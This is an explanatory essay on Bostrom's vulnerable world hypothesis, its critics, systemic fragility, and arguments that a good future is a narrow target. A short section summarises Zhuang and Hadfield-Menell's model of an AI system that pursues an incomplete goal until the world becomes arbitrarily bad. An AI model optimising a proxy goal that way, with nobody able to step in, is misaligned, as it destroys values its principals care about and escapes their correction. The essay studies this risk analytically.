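Motives matter more when few people have the destructive power. If a new biological weapon at first required specialist training and equipment, screening the staff of certain laboratories could provide several years of protection. Bostrom notes that the United States has paid more attention to such screening since the anthrax letters of 2001, but someone rejected there could look for a country with laxer rules. Where the danger comes from a few powerful states (Type-2a), it could help a great deal if even one or two of them changed their attitude. The ability to strike first without much risk would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help much less where the danger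 comes from small harms by very many people (Type-2b).

Bostrom considers several more ordinary precautions. Deterrence does not work on people who would attack even if they were certain to get caught. Greater caution can prevent some accidents, but only if less cautious people do not soon try the same thing. Secrecy tends to fail, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, and can backfire. When scientists debated whether to publish certain research on bird flu, the controversy drew more attention to it than quiet publication would have.

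### The High-tech Panopticon

In a case like "easy nukes", the state would have to notice anyone who began preparing an attack and stop them in time. Whether it could succeed depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and how much they resemble innocent activities. Bostrom thinks that a state that made full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

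Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

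Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways someone could use such a system. In one variation he sketches, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous clip, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags.

Bostrom calculates that a system costing about 140 dollars per person per year could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published the paper in 2019, there were about 7.8 billion people, so the total would have been about 1.09 trillion dollars. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output in 2019 was 88.5 trillion dollars at market exchange rates, which makes the cost 1.2 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries,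 the IMF puts output at 140.6 trillion and the World Bank at 133 trillion, and the cost is about 0.8 per cent of either figure. Bostrom's claim therefore holds at purchasing-power parity but narrowly fails at market rates. At the same 140 dollars per person, the cost in 2026 would be about 0.9 per cent of the IMF's projected output at market rates and about 0.5 per cent at purchasing-power parity.

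The price is more doubtful than the percentage. Bostrom suggests that the cost might fall to 140 dollars, but does not estimate what the system would actually cost. At that price, one officer earning 14,000 dollars a year would use up the whole budget for a hundred wearers, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. Bostrom expects cameras, data storage and computing to keep getting cheaper, and thinks the system would plausibly save money at 140 dollars. If it worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and governments could then spend less on police, courts and prisons.

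Bostrom sees two ways a society might come to accept a system of preventive policing. People might allow more and more monitoring because it is convenient, until full surveillance is only a small step away. Or a clear threat might frighten governments into building the system quickly. In the "easy nukes" scenario, he thinks there would probably be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. If a danger gives no such clear warning, the public may never support strong measures against it.

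### Which remedy for which vulnerability

Domestic policing is less useful when states themselves are the danger, as in a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance could make it easier to check whether countries are keeping to treaties, but he thinks it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would make this kind of vulnerability worse.

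To deal with "safe first strike", the world would need a reliable way to make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives to break an agreement or refuse to sign one. A global institution with this power could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It could also keep some nuclear weapons of its own, in case a country tried to rebuild its arsenal. Bostrom remarks that the solution then becomes trivial. But this follows from what he means by effective global governance, and he says little about how anyone would create it.

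Global governance is usually the main remedy for Type-2b vulnerabilities too. In "worse global warming", dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a state can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. But each state would like the others to bear the cost of cutting emissions. Surveillance could matter more in Bostrom's "runaway mob" scenario, in which a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, and keeps growing. An invention that let criminal organisations expand in a similar way might be impossible to control without new surveillance powers.

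Some vulnerabilities would require both remedies. If a single release of a biological agent could kill billions, one country without adequate controls would endanger everyone else. That country might be otherwise well run and refuse to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, except that it would impose a far larger risk on its neighbours. Every state would need extremely effective policing, and some form of global governance would have to ensure that each had it.

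Neither preventive policing nor global governance would directly prevent a pure accident (Type-0), since by definition even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with the experiment. But if someone discovered the danger in time, the two capacities could stop others from repeating it. Bostrom claims that together they would stabilise most, but not all, vulnerabilities.

The capacities could be quite narrow. The police would need to be able to stop only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and the global institution would need to settle only disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. For the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the arrangement would not even have to be fully legitimate. A single superpower that could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

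### Why waiting for a warning may fail

Bostrom doubts that the world would act quickly enough if it waited for a particular danger to appear. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat. Scrapping most of their weapons could have greatly reduced the risk and saved the world more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort led to only limited disarmament. Perhaps governments would have tried harder if the danger had been greater, but Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to rely on that when the fate of civilisation is at stake. He acknowledges that governments dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer. But negotiating an agreement and setting up institutions to carry it out takes time, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

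Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory published an article last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. The chance to respond could even pass before a response begins, if people can deny the danger until it is too late, or if nobody can explain it without revealing how to cause the destruction.

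Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby. This would make oppression more likely, and he quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that home cameras would be hard to get rid of and dangerous in the wrong hands, even if the police needed a warrant to switch them on. As safeguards, the system could require permission from several independent parties before it operates, and show each official only the information they need. Bostrom also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a more reckless one begun in a crisis.

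A system on standby would still work much better against some dangers than others. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the authorities could switch it on after the first city was destroyed and perhaps save most of the others. If the first release of a pathogen could kill billions, they would have to learn of the danger before anyone released it. Without that warning, the system would need to be running already, at least in the places where the first attackers were likely to work.

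### How far the argument goes

Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with limited measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. They could also restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, rather than let anyone buy a synthesis machine. He warns that such measures would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

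Bostrom thinks the strength of this reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. At 5 per cent, the reason is about a tenth as strong as at 50 per cent. The harm that surveillance might do to a free society does not shrink with that probability, because people would have to live with the system even if the urn contained no black ball. Bostrom mentions several serious drawbacks, including the possibility that a bad world government could never be replaced, and benefits such as less crime and fewer wars, but he does not weigh them against one another.

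His argument therefore gives a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh. Readers can easily mistake this for a recommendation. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the essay had presented Bostrom's proposal as a plan that would cure everything. The author agreed that some of the wording had been sloppy.

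## Critics who doubt the hypothesis or place the danger elsewhere

One objection to the vulnerable world hypothesis is that it may be true for an uninteresting reason. Given enough time, even a tiny risk of disaster is almost certain to produce one. If the chance of devastation is *h* in every century, and the centuries are independent, the chance of at least one devastation within *t* centuries is:

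1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>

This chance approaches 1 as *t* grows, as long as *h* is above zero. If *h* is one in 10,000, the chance passes 50 per cent after about 690,000 years and 95 per cent after about three million. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the same arithmetic to argue that humanity has practically no chance of lasting ten billion years if it faces a risk of one in 10,000 every century.

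If the hypothesis means only that devastation will happen eventually, someone could accept it without believing anything alarming about technology. The simplest version of the urn has the same problem. If each new invention has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one is about 95 per cent after three million inventions. How worrying that is depends on how long those inventions take.

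The hypothesis is informative only if it means that, at some level of capability, devastation would follow soon unless people had left the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom's wording does not quite guarantee this. "At some point" applies to when people attain the dangerous capabilities, and the definition sets no limit on how long the devastation may take after that. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that devastates civilisation is one in a thousand per year, and that a strong world government would remove it. Without such a government, the chance of such a war over 5,000 years is more than 99 per cent, so existing weapons would already satisfy the definition. But Bostrom holds that nobody has drawn a black ball yet and that it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, so he presumably means something stronger.

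Other passages support the stronger reading. Bostrom expects "moderately easy bio-doom" to destroy civilisation "within a few years", but he hesitates to call "moderately easy nukes" a vulnerability, although the attacks in that world could continue for centuries. In an endnote he sets aside the risk that builds up from natural disasters while civilisation waits, which he discusses separately as the "bleeding world hypothesis". This exclusion covers asteroids, but not a small and constant risk of nuclear war.

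A defender could repair the definition by adding a time limit. For devastation to be 95 per cent likely within fifty years, the risk has to be about 5.8 per cent per year. At one in a thousand per year, the chance over fifty years is less than 5 per cent, so the nuclear example would no longer count. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the stricter hypothesis is easier to doubt. But Bostrom's argument for surveillance seems to need the stricter version, since a danger that takes thousands of years to arrive leaves time to try gentler remedies. The triviality objection therefore applies to the hypothesis as well as the urn, but mostly shows that the hypothesis needs better wording. The formula also assumes that the risk never falls, which is a separate dispute.

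### Hanson on trends and on governance

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected to the general mood when Bostrom released his paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He acknowledged that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable. But many people in the technology world were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. Hanson was sceptical, and had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

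He later cited the writer Kevin Kelly in support, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons also needed large support teams. A bomb that kills a million times as many people as a rifle, but costs a million times as much, does not make someone with a few hundred dollars any more dangerous.

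Lethality per dollar may be a poor guide to which weapons a small group can get. One reader replied to Hanson that a group that steals a weapon does not pay what it cost to build.

A defender's best reply is that the hypothesis concerns inventions nobody has made yet. Nobody could have predicted nuclear fission from a chart of weapons drawn in 1932. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the line for small groups would have stayed flat until the discovery and then jumped. Two of Bostrom's other types, the incentive to strike first (Type-2a) and the build-up of many small harms (Type-2b), do not require individuals to become more dangerous. Even so, a long flat record would be some evidence that such jumps are rare, and Bostrom's imagined examples do not show how likely they are. If Hanson is right about the trend, the hypothesis is less probable, particularly for easy weapons, but it could still be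 true.

Hanson also worries about relying on governance. Bostrom says almost nothing about its drawbacks because he considers them already well known. Hanson answers that the literature covers its advantages too, so anyone who looks for overlooked advantages should also look for overlooked drawbacks.

Hanson also worries about planning around extreme cases, and quotes the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that weak governance lets somebody destroy civilisation, and the same chance that a strong world government becomes a permanent tyranny. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the tyranny might be anything from a hundred times less likely than the destruction to a hundred times more likely. That comparison seems too uncertain to base a policy on. Hanson thinks that existing governments respond especially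 badly to extreme scenarios, citing how policymakers treated those about nanotechnology. He suggests improving governance first, so that people can gain the benefits of having more of it without the drawbacks.

A defender can answer that an unlikely disaster may still account for most of the expected harm, and that ignoring extreme cases is itself a gamble. Bostrom also offers only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger governance, which the drawbacks Hanson raises could outweigh. Hanson's worry is therefore about what people should do if the hypothesis is or might be true, and is not a reason to think it false.

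### The fragile world hypothesis

A civilisation might also collapse without drawing a black ball. David Manheim suggests in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that harmless and useful inventions could cause a collapse as they accumulate, because each one adds to the number of things that have to keep working. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, the system will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

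Manheim finds the urn too simple for this idea and replaces it with an explore-exploit problem, a choice between using what you already know and looking for something better. In the standard example, a gambler has a limited number of coins and a row of slot machines with unknown odds. One machine returns two coins for one slightly more than half the time, so staying with it makes money slowly. Another might return fifty coins a quarter of the time, or 12.5 on average, but the gambler must spend coins to look for it, and it may not exist.

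In Manheim's version, a robot, which represents civilisation, searches a landscape for rewards, which represent new technologies. Unlike the gambler, the robot can be trapped or destroyed. Bostrom's black balls are fatal traps in the landscape, and differential technological development means fencing off the areas that probably contain them. A robot that is too timid misses most of the rewards, and one that is too bold eventually falls into a trap. But the robot also changes the ground as it moves, and may dig so much that its next step causes an avalanche or collapses a mine. The danger of each step therefore depends on all the earlier digging, whereas in the simplest urn a white ball causes no further trouble once drawn.

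The mathematics behind Manheim's worry is simple. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that the system fails is:

1 − (1 − *F*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *F*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *F<sub>N</sub>*)

A system with ten components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing that year. With a hundred equally reliable components, the chance is 63 per cent.

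Manheim's main example is farming. An old family farm depended on the family who ran it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any one of these could eventually stop the farm, but there were few of them, and a farmer in trouble could often borrow from neighbours who did not have the same problem. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, computer chips and the factories that make them, an internet connection, software on remote servers, lenders, and regulators. If the servers fail, a corn farm may be unable to run its irrigation, and a dairy farm that keeps its records online may end up unable to feed its cows because it no longer knows what feed it has or what it usually orders. The same failure would also affect the neighbours. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet.

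Manheim accepts that the hypothesis is false if any of its three assumptions is false. The first is that new technology will keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. The second is that economic growth will not make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford backups. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future with such abundance, but Manheim notes that fierce competition could use up the surplus. The third is that weak points will stay hard to find, so some failures will come as a surprise. If engineers could predict every failure, they could put backups exactly where they were needed.

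Fragile systems could break from time to time without ending civilisation. Manheim thinks they would end it only if people could not go back to simpler systems, perhaps because they had scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them had retired. Failures would also have to be rare enough that people built far beyond the safe point before anything went wrong. In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018), an earlier draft, he calls this a "complexity overhang". Small failures are useful because they prompt people to look for weaknesses and pay for repairs. If companies invest just enough to prevent most small failures, the system keeps growing and the eventual failure is much larger.

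Failures must also spread from one system to another, or have a common cause. Manheim's evidence for this is more concrete. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down. He also cites a study of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12 to 13 per cent of a firm's direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. These cases make large failures more believable, but they are far from showing that civilisation could collapse this way.

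Companies have little reason to fix the problem on their own, because resilience is a public good. Suppose a firm is worth 100 million dollars, and its failure would cost everyone else 900 million. A backup system that removes a 2 per cent risk of failure saves the firm 2 million in expectation and society as a whole 20 million. If the system costs 5 million, the firm will not buy it, even though its expected benefit to society is four times its price.

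Computer networks appear to be a counterexample, since they are extremely complex but rarely collapse. Manheim agrees that they are not fragile in this way, but points out that engineers designed them to survive failures. If each of the hundred components in the formula has a backup that fails independently, also with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that the whole system fails drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if every backup is an identical copy and the same flaw disables both at once, the chance may stay near 63 per cent.

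Manheim therefore does not expect resilience to appear unless someone designs it, and even then it covers only the faults the designers expected. He contrasts this with ecosystems, in which many species can fill the same role. Market competition might provide similar variety, but he thinks the evidence is against it, because global markets are consolidating and large banks spread the 2007 crisis rather than absorbing it.

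Manheim claims that the risk of collapse grows as technology accumulates. This makes his hypothesis more substantial than the word "indefinitely" might suggest. The triviality objection would apply if he claimed only a constant risk, since even that would approach certainty if development went on for long enough. The 2018 draft made the growing risk clearer by referring to "ever-smaller shocks" that would be enough for complete collapse. Manheim also concedes there that a complexity overhang alone would not cause extinction, since some self-sufficient group would probably survive even if food supplies almost completely failed. He fears that the collapse would be slow enough for hungry outsiders to find such groups and fight over what they had.

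### Whether fragility counts against Bostrom

Manheim agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and effective global governance could reduce the danger. He argues that Bostrom's other two remedies, preventive policing and a narrower range of human motives, would not help, because people who build efficient supply chains aren't trying to destroy anything. Surveillance through a "freedom tag" would show ordinary business decisions, such as a manager ordering from the cheapest supplier. Manheim would rather have governments and other funders invest in technologies that promote resilience, and consider how any new technology might fail and what else would fail with it.

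The two sets of remedies can also conflict. Leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, as Bostrom suggests, would make misuse easier to detect, but by Manheim's reasoning it would also make a whole field of medicine and research dependent on those suppliers. The same would be true of a worldwide surveillance network if the police lost the ability to work without it.

A defender of Bostrom can accept nearly all of this. Bostrom's formal definition allows for inventions that are dangerous only in combination, and his Type-2b vulnerabilities cover harms that accumulate from many people's ordinary choices. Manheim himself compares underinvestment in resilience to Bostrom's example of climate change. He presents fragility as a fifth kind of vulnerable world and writes that it does not contradict Bostrom. If Manheim is right, the vulnerable world hypothesis is true even if the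 urn contains no black ball.

The urn metaphor is weaker, however, and would be better if each ball drawn could change the colour of those left. Some inventions, as more things came to depend on them, would darken other balls, while a new vaccine technology might lighten a group of biological ones. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* notes that the implications of Bostrom's hypothesis depend on how we interpret the urn, and this is an example. If the colours never change, each draw only adds to the danger, so it makes sense to want fewer draws. But if some draws make the rest safer, stopping early might leave civilisation with the dangerous inventions and without the protective ones.

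Manheim's fragility also fits Type-2b imperfectly. In Bostrom's example of that type, "worse global warming," people know which emissions cause the harm, so a sufficiently strong global institution could restrict them. If fragility is as hard to see as Manheim assumes, a perfectly coordinated world might build the same brittle systems, believing they were safe. That would be more like a Type-0 accident, and stronger governance would help only if someone could find the weak points.

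### Interacting failures

Manheim's idea belongs to the wider field of systemic risk research, which studies how small disruptions spread through connected systems. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, connect this field with research on the worst disasters, roughly those that kill a tenth of humanity or more. They argue that lists of catastrophic risks tend to confuse a risk with a hazard, the event that sets off a disaster. A disaster's severity also depends on the vulnerability of the system it strikes and on amplification, the process by which the damage spreads. A nuclear war, for example, might starve people far from any explosion by cooling the climate.

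They identify three trends that they think have made the world more vulnerable. It has become more connected, with the number of air passengers rising from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019. It has become less diverse, with a few staple grains, grown in a few countries and sold by a few companies, providing a growing share of its food. And most people now depend for their survival on technology that no single person fully understands.

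Connections spread large shocks but also protect against small ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow an example in which someone ties together a hundred ladders that are leaning against a wall. Each ladder is then much less likely to fall, but if one falls they all do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each loose ladder has a 1 per cent chance of falling in a year, so that one falls in an average year and all hundred practically never fall together. Tied together, they have a 0.1 per cent chance of all falling. The average number of falls per year drops from one to 0.1. Because most years pass without an accident, the owner would have every reason to think the rope was an improvement until all the ladders fell, even though it had made losing all of them at once more likely.

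The evidence that interacting failures matter more than single technologies is weak. The paper is a review that offers a conceptual framework but no new data, and its real cases show amplification on a smaller scale. Billions of dollars in trade were lost when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and air travel helped turn a local outbreak of COVID-19 into a pandemic, but neither came close to killing a tenth of humanity. Figures on air travel and food trade can show that the world is more connected, but not how much more likely this makes a global collapse, particularly since the same connections prevent smaller disasters. Arnscheidt and colleagues do not try to estimate how much of the total risk comes from interactions. Several of the hazards they consider most serious, such as nuclear weapons and advanced AI, are technologies that would also worry Bostrom.

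A defender can add that some weapons would need very little amplification. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, more varied crops and spare factories would help the survivors but not prevent the devastation. For less extreme weapons, vulnerability could determine whether an attack crosses Bostrom's threshold. The loss of twenty cities would be terrible in any case, but plentiful reserves might keep it from leading to famine. Research on systemic risk therefore affects how likely the hypothesis is to be true and which inventions would count as black balls, but it doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

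Arnscheidt and colleagues differ from Bostrom more sharply on who creates the danger. They cite an argument by Luke Kemp, a co-author, that a small number of "agents of doom" create the hazards in pursuit of power and profit. They add that 78 companies and state producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, that nine states have nuclear weapons, and that a handful of companies lead the development of AI. They want democratic control over such actors and institutions that can adapt quickly, but warn that any system built to govern a complex world adds to its complexity. Bostrom could reply that his Type-2a vulnerabilities already concern a few powerful actors. The emissions figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the companies sell their fuel to billions of people, as Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge.

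Their last category, latent risk, bears on whether devastation would be permanent. It covers dangers that people create now but that become active only if something else happens. If governments were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. The survivors of a global collapse might also struggle to industrialise again because earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels, though they could take metal from the ruins of cities, which is much easier than mining it. Bostrom treats civilisational devastation as less serious than existential catastrophe largely because survivors can rebuild. That difference shrinks as a civilisation uses up or forgets what it would need to start again.

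## The view that most of the future's value lies in a narrow target

A civilisation that never collapses could still have a future worth very little. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but no objection to repetition. It works out which experience is best and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nothing has gone wrong by the mind's own standards, but most people would think the future had lost nearly all its value, even though the mind lacks only one of the many things they care about.

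In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the mind seeks the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In a third, the mind makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He claims only that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would.

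Yudkowsky thinks a mind could be extremely intelligent and still see nothing wrong with endless repetition. Expecting it to object, in his view, confuses wanting novelty for its own sake with wanting it because it is useful. Exploration is useful to almost any agent, because there may be a better option somewhere. But Manheim's gambler, who tries different slot machines to win coins, has no reason to keep trying them once he is sure he has found the best one. Humans get bored even then, because they want novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky regards this boredom as a peculiar product of human evolution, so other minds could lack it.

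He would welcome a future unlike the present, such as a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks the wish for a strange and varied universe is itself a human value, and that such a universe will not appear unless somebody who shares this value works to create it.

The examples are persuasive partly because, in them, one mind controls everything and pursues its goal to the limit. If billions of people with different values shared the future, someone who never got bored would spoil only their own part of it.

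### A formal version

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalized part of this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of them. They worked out when pursuing such a goal endlessly makes the world arbitrarily bad for that person. Roughly, the attributes must compete for limited resources, so that the system can eventually raise the ones in its goal only by lowering the others, and the harm from lowering the others must have no limit.

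Suppose that a society can divide 100 units of resources between comfort, friendship and novelty, and that the value of the result is the sum of the base-ten logarithms of the three amounts. The society starts with 10 units on each and 70 unused, for a value of 3. A system whose goal leaves out novelty first divides the 70 unused units equally between the other two, which raises the value to 4.31. The best possible division would give 4.57, so the incomplete goal has worked well so far. But the system then starts to take resources from novelty. When novelty has only a thousandth of a unit left, the combined contribution of comfort and friendship has risen from 3.31 to 3.40, but the total value has fallen to 0.40 and can keep falling without limit as the amount left for novelty approaches zero.

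If a law reserved 10 units for novelty, the system would have to stop at 4.31. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that outcomes can be better if the person can revise the goal as the system proceeds. Their result supports Yudkowsky's fear for cases in which something optimises very hard for a goal that leaves out an important value, and nobody can step in. The mathematics doesn't show how likely such cases are.

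### What counts as a good future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a broader claim that does not depend on a single powerful mind. They compare reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A large island is easier to reach, but a good navigator can find a small one. Their essay is about the size of the island, which is a separate question from whether people would steer towards it, through moral agreement or by trading with one another.

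Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, so only about one future in 10,000 would be better. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent. These percentages come from comparing gambles, with extinction valued at zero. They then ask how likely a mostly-great future would be if humanity survived but nobody tried any harder than today to bring about whatever is best. They call a moral view fussy if it implies that the chance is very low, say less than 1 per cent, and more easygoing the higher the chance it implies.

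They concede that fussiness is not the obvious position. If some pleasant future scores less than 50, then a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than the pleasant future for certain, because the gamble's expected score is 0.6 × 90 = 54. Most people would presumably find that hard to believe.

### Moral catastrophes, past and future

Since the start of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case with this history, arguing that these came from people's moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and that often even the victims did not see that the practices were wrong.

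They also think we are living through a moral catastrophe. Tens of billions of farmed animals lead miserable lives every year, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People who are unmoved by this may see some other catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Someone who cares equally about people in every country can point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. On most religious views, the majority of humanity follows the wrong faith or none.

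These views cannot all be right, but nearly all of them imply that a rich and scientifically advanced civilisation has lost much of the value it could have had. A richer one would not necessarily do the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a person whose life is going well except for severe chronic pain. The person's quality of life may be low now, but a cure could make it close to ideal. Perhaps further growth and better technology would fix the world's problems in the same way.

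They test this idea on their "common-sense utopia", the rich, free and peaceful society that might turn out to own digital beings and treat them badly. Its citizens could also be wrong about how many people there should be. Suppose the same resources could support either a million lives with a wellbeing of 10 each or 10,000 lives with a wellbeing of 100 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the large population is worth ten million and the small one only one million, so choosing the small one would lose 90 per cent of the value. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some threshold and subtract any shortfall. With a threshold of 12, the small population is worth 880,000 and the large one *minus* two million, which is worse than having nobody at all.

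Theories of wellbeing could similarly come to recommend very different things. Today they mostly agree on what to do, because money, health and education tend to give people pleasure, as well as friendship, knowledge and what they want. But an advanced civilisation could build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss and have no autonomy or growth. If only conscious experience matters, filling the universe with these machines might be close to ideal, and a civilisation of scholars and artists would be an enormous waste. But the machines would be an enormous waste if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves.

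Impatience could also destroy a great deal of value. Suppose that a society in 2100 values each year 2 per cent less than the one before, and can make the next year one unit better by making every year from 2300 onwards half a unit worse. At that discount rate, the later losses add up to only about half a unit, so the society makes the trade. If the civilisation lasts a million years and every year matters equally, the loss is about 500,000 units.

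For many of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable view. Some environmentalists would consider it a catastrophe if people settled other star systems. But if people left those systems as a permanent nature reserve, anyone who prefers a planet of flourishing lives to barren rock would consider that a loss of nearly all the value the future could have had.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that utopia looks easy to reach partly because of how human desires work. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and want something else. Each improvement to society might likewise reveal how much further there was to go. But Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the comparison could be misleading, since people in a badly flawed future might be completely content. These people might even have engineered their children to be satisfied with it.

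### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it may be more accurate to calculate a future's value by multiplying the scores of its good features than by averaging them. A society that scored 1 on nine features and 0.1 on the tenth would have an average of 0.91 but a product of only 0.1, so one mistake matters much more when the scores are multiplied. They compare this to a person who has good health, close friends and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression. The person's life is only one problem away from being among the best, but may be closer in quality to an average life.

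Many small flaws can do as much damage as one large one. A future that scores 0.8 on each of ten factors has a value of only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, when the factors are multiplied. To reach 0.9 overall, it would have to average about 0.99 across the factors.

In the essay's own version, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. With five factors it is about 0.03. Three futures in four score less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores more than 0.48. By the essay's stricter definition, the best feasible future is the one-in-ten-thousand case, which scores about 0.64. A mostly-great future then needs to score at least 0.32. Only about six futures in a thousand do, so even with five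 factors the model is fussy by the 1 per cent standard.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well might also be unusually good at dividing up the galaxies. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, the expected value of the future is one-sixth, more than five times as high as under independence, and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great. Nobody knows how many factors there are or how strongly they are correlated. The model shows how a future could seem good in most respects and still lose most of its value, but its numbers are not evidence that this will happen.

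### Which moral views are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to show that fussiness follows from most plausible moral views, regardless of exactly which mistakes are on the list. They first ask whether a view is bounded, meaning it sets an upper limit on how good any world could be.

**Unbounded views** set no upper limit on how good the world can be. Under total utilitarianism, for example, adding happy people always makes the world better. On a view like this, the most value people can achieve is roughly proportional to their resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future.

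A society that filled every galaxy could still fall far short of the best possible future if it used the galaxies' resources in the wrong way. Suppose that the best use of a star's resources produces 100 units of value and an ordinary happy society produces one. Putting happy societies around every star would achieve only 1 per cent of the possible value. A mostly-great future would require putting nearly half of the stars to the best use.

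Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the gap between the best use and an ordinary good one is probably very large. They cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect him of exaggerating. This is weak evidence about what minds unlike ours could experience, and an intense experience is not always a valuable one. They add that someone unsure whether the gap is huge should still expect it to be large on average, because the cases in which it is huge raise the average.

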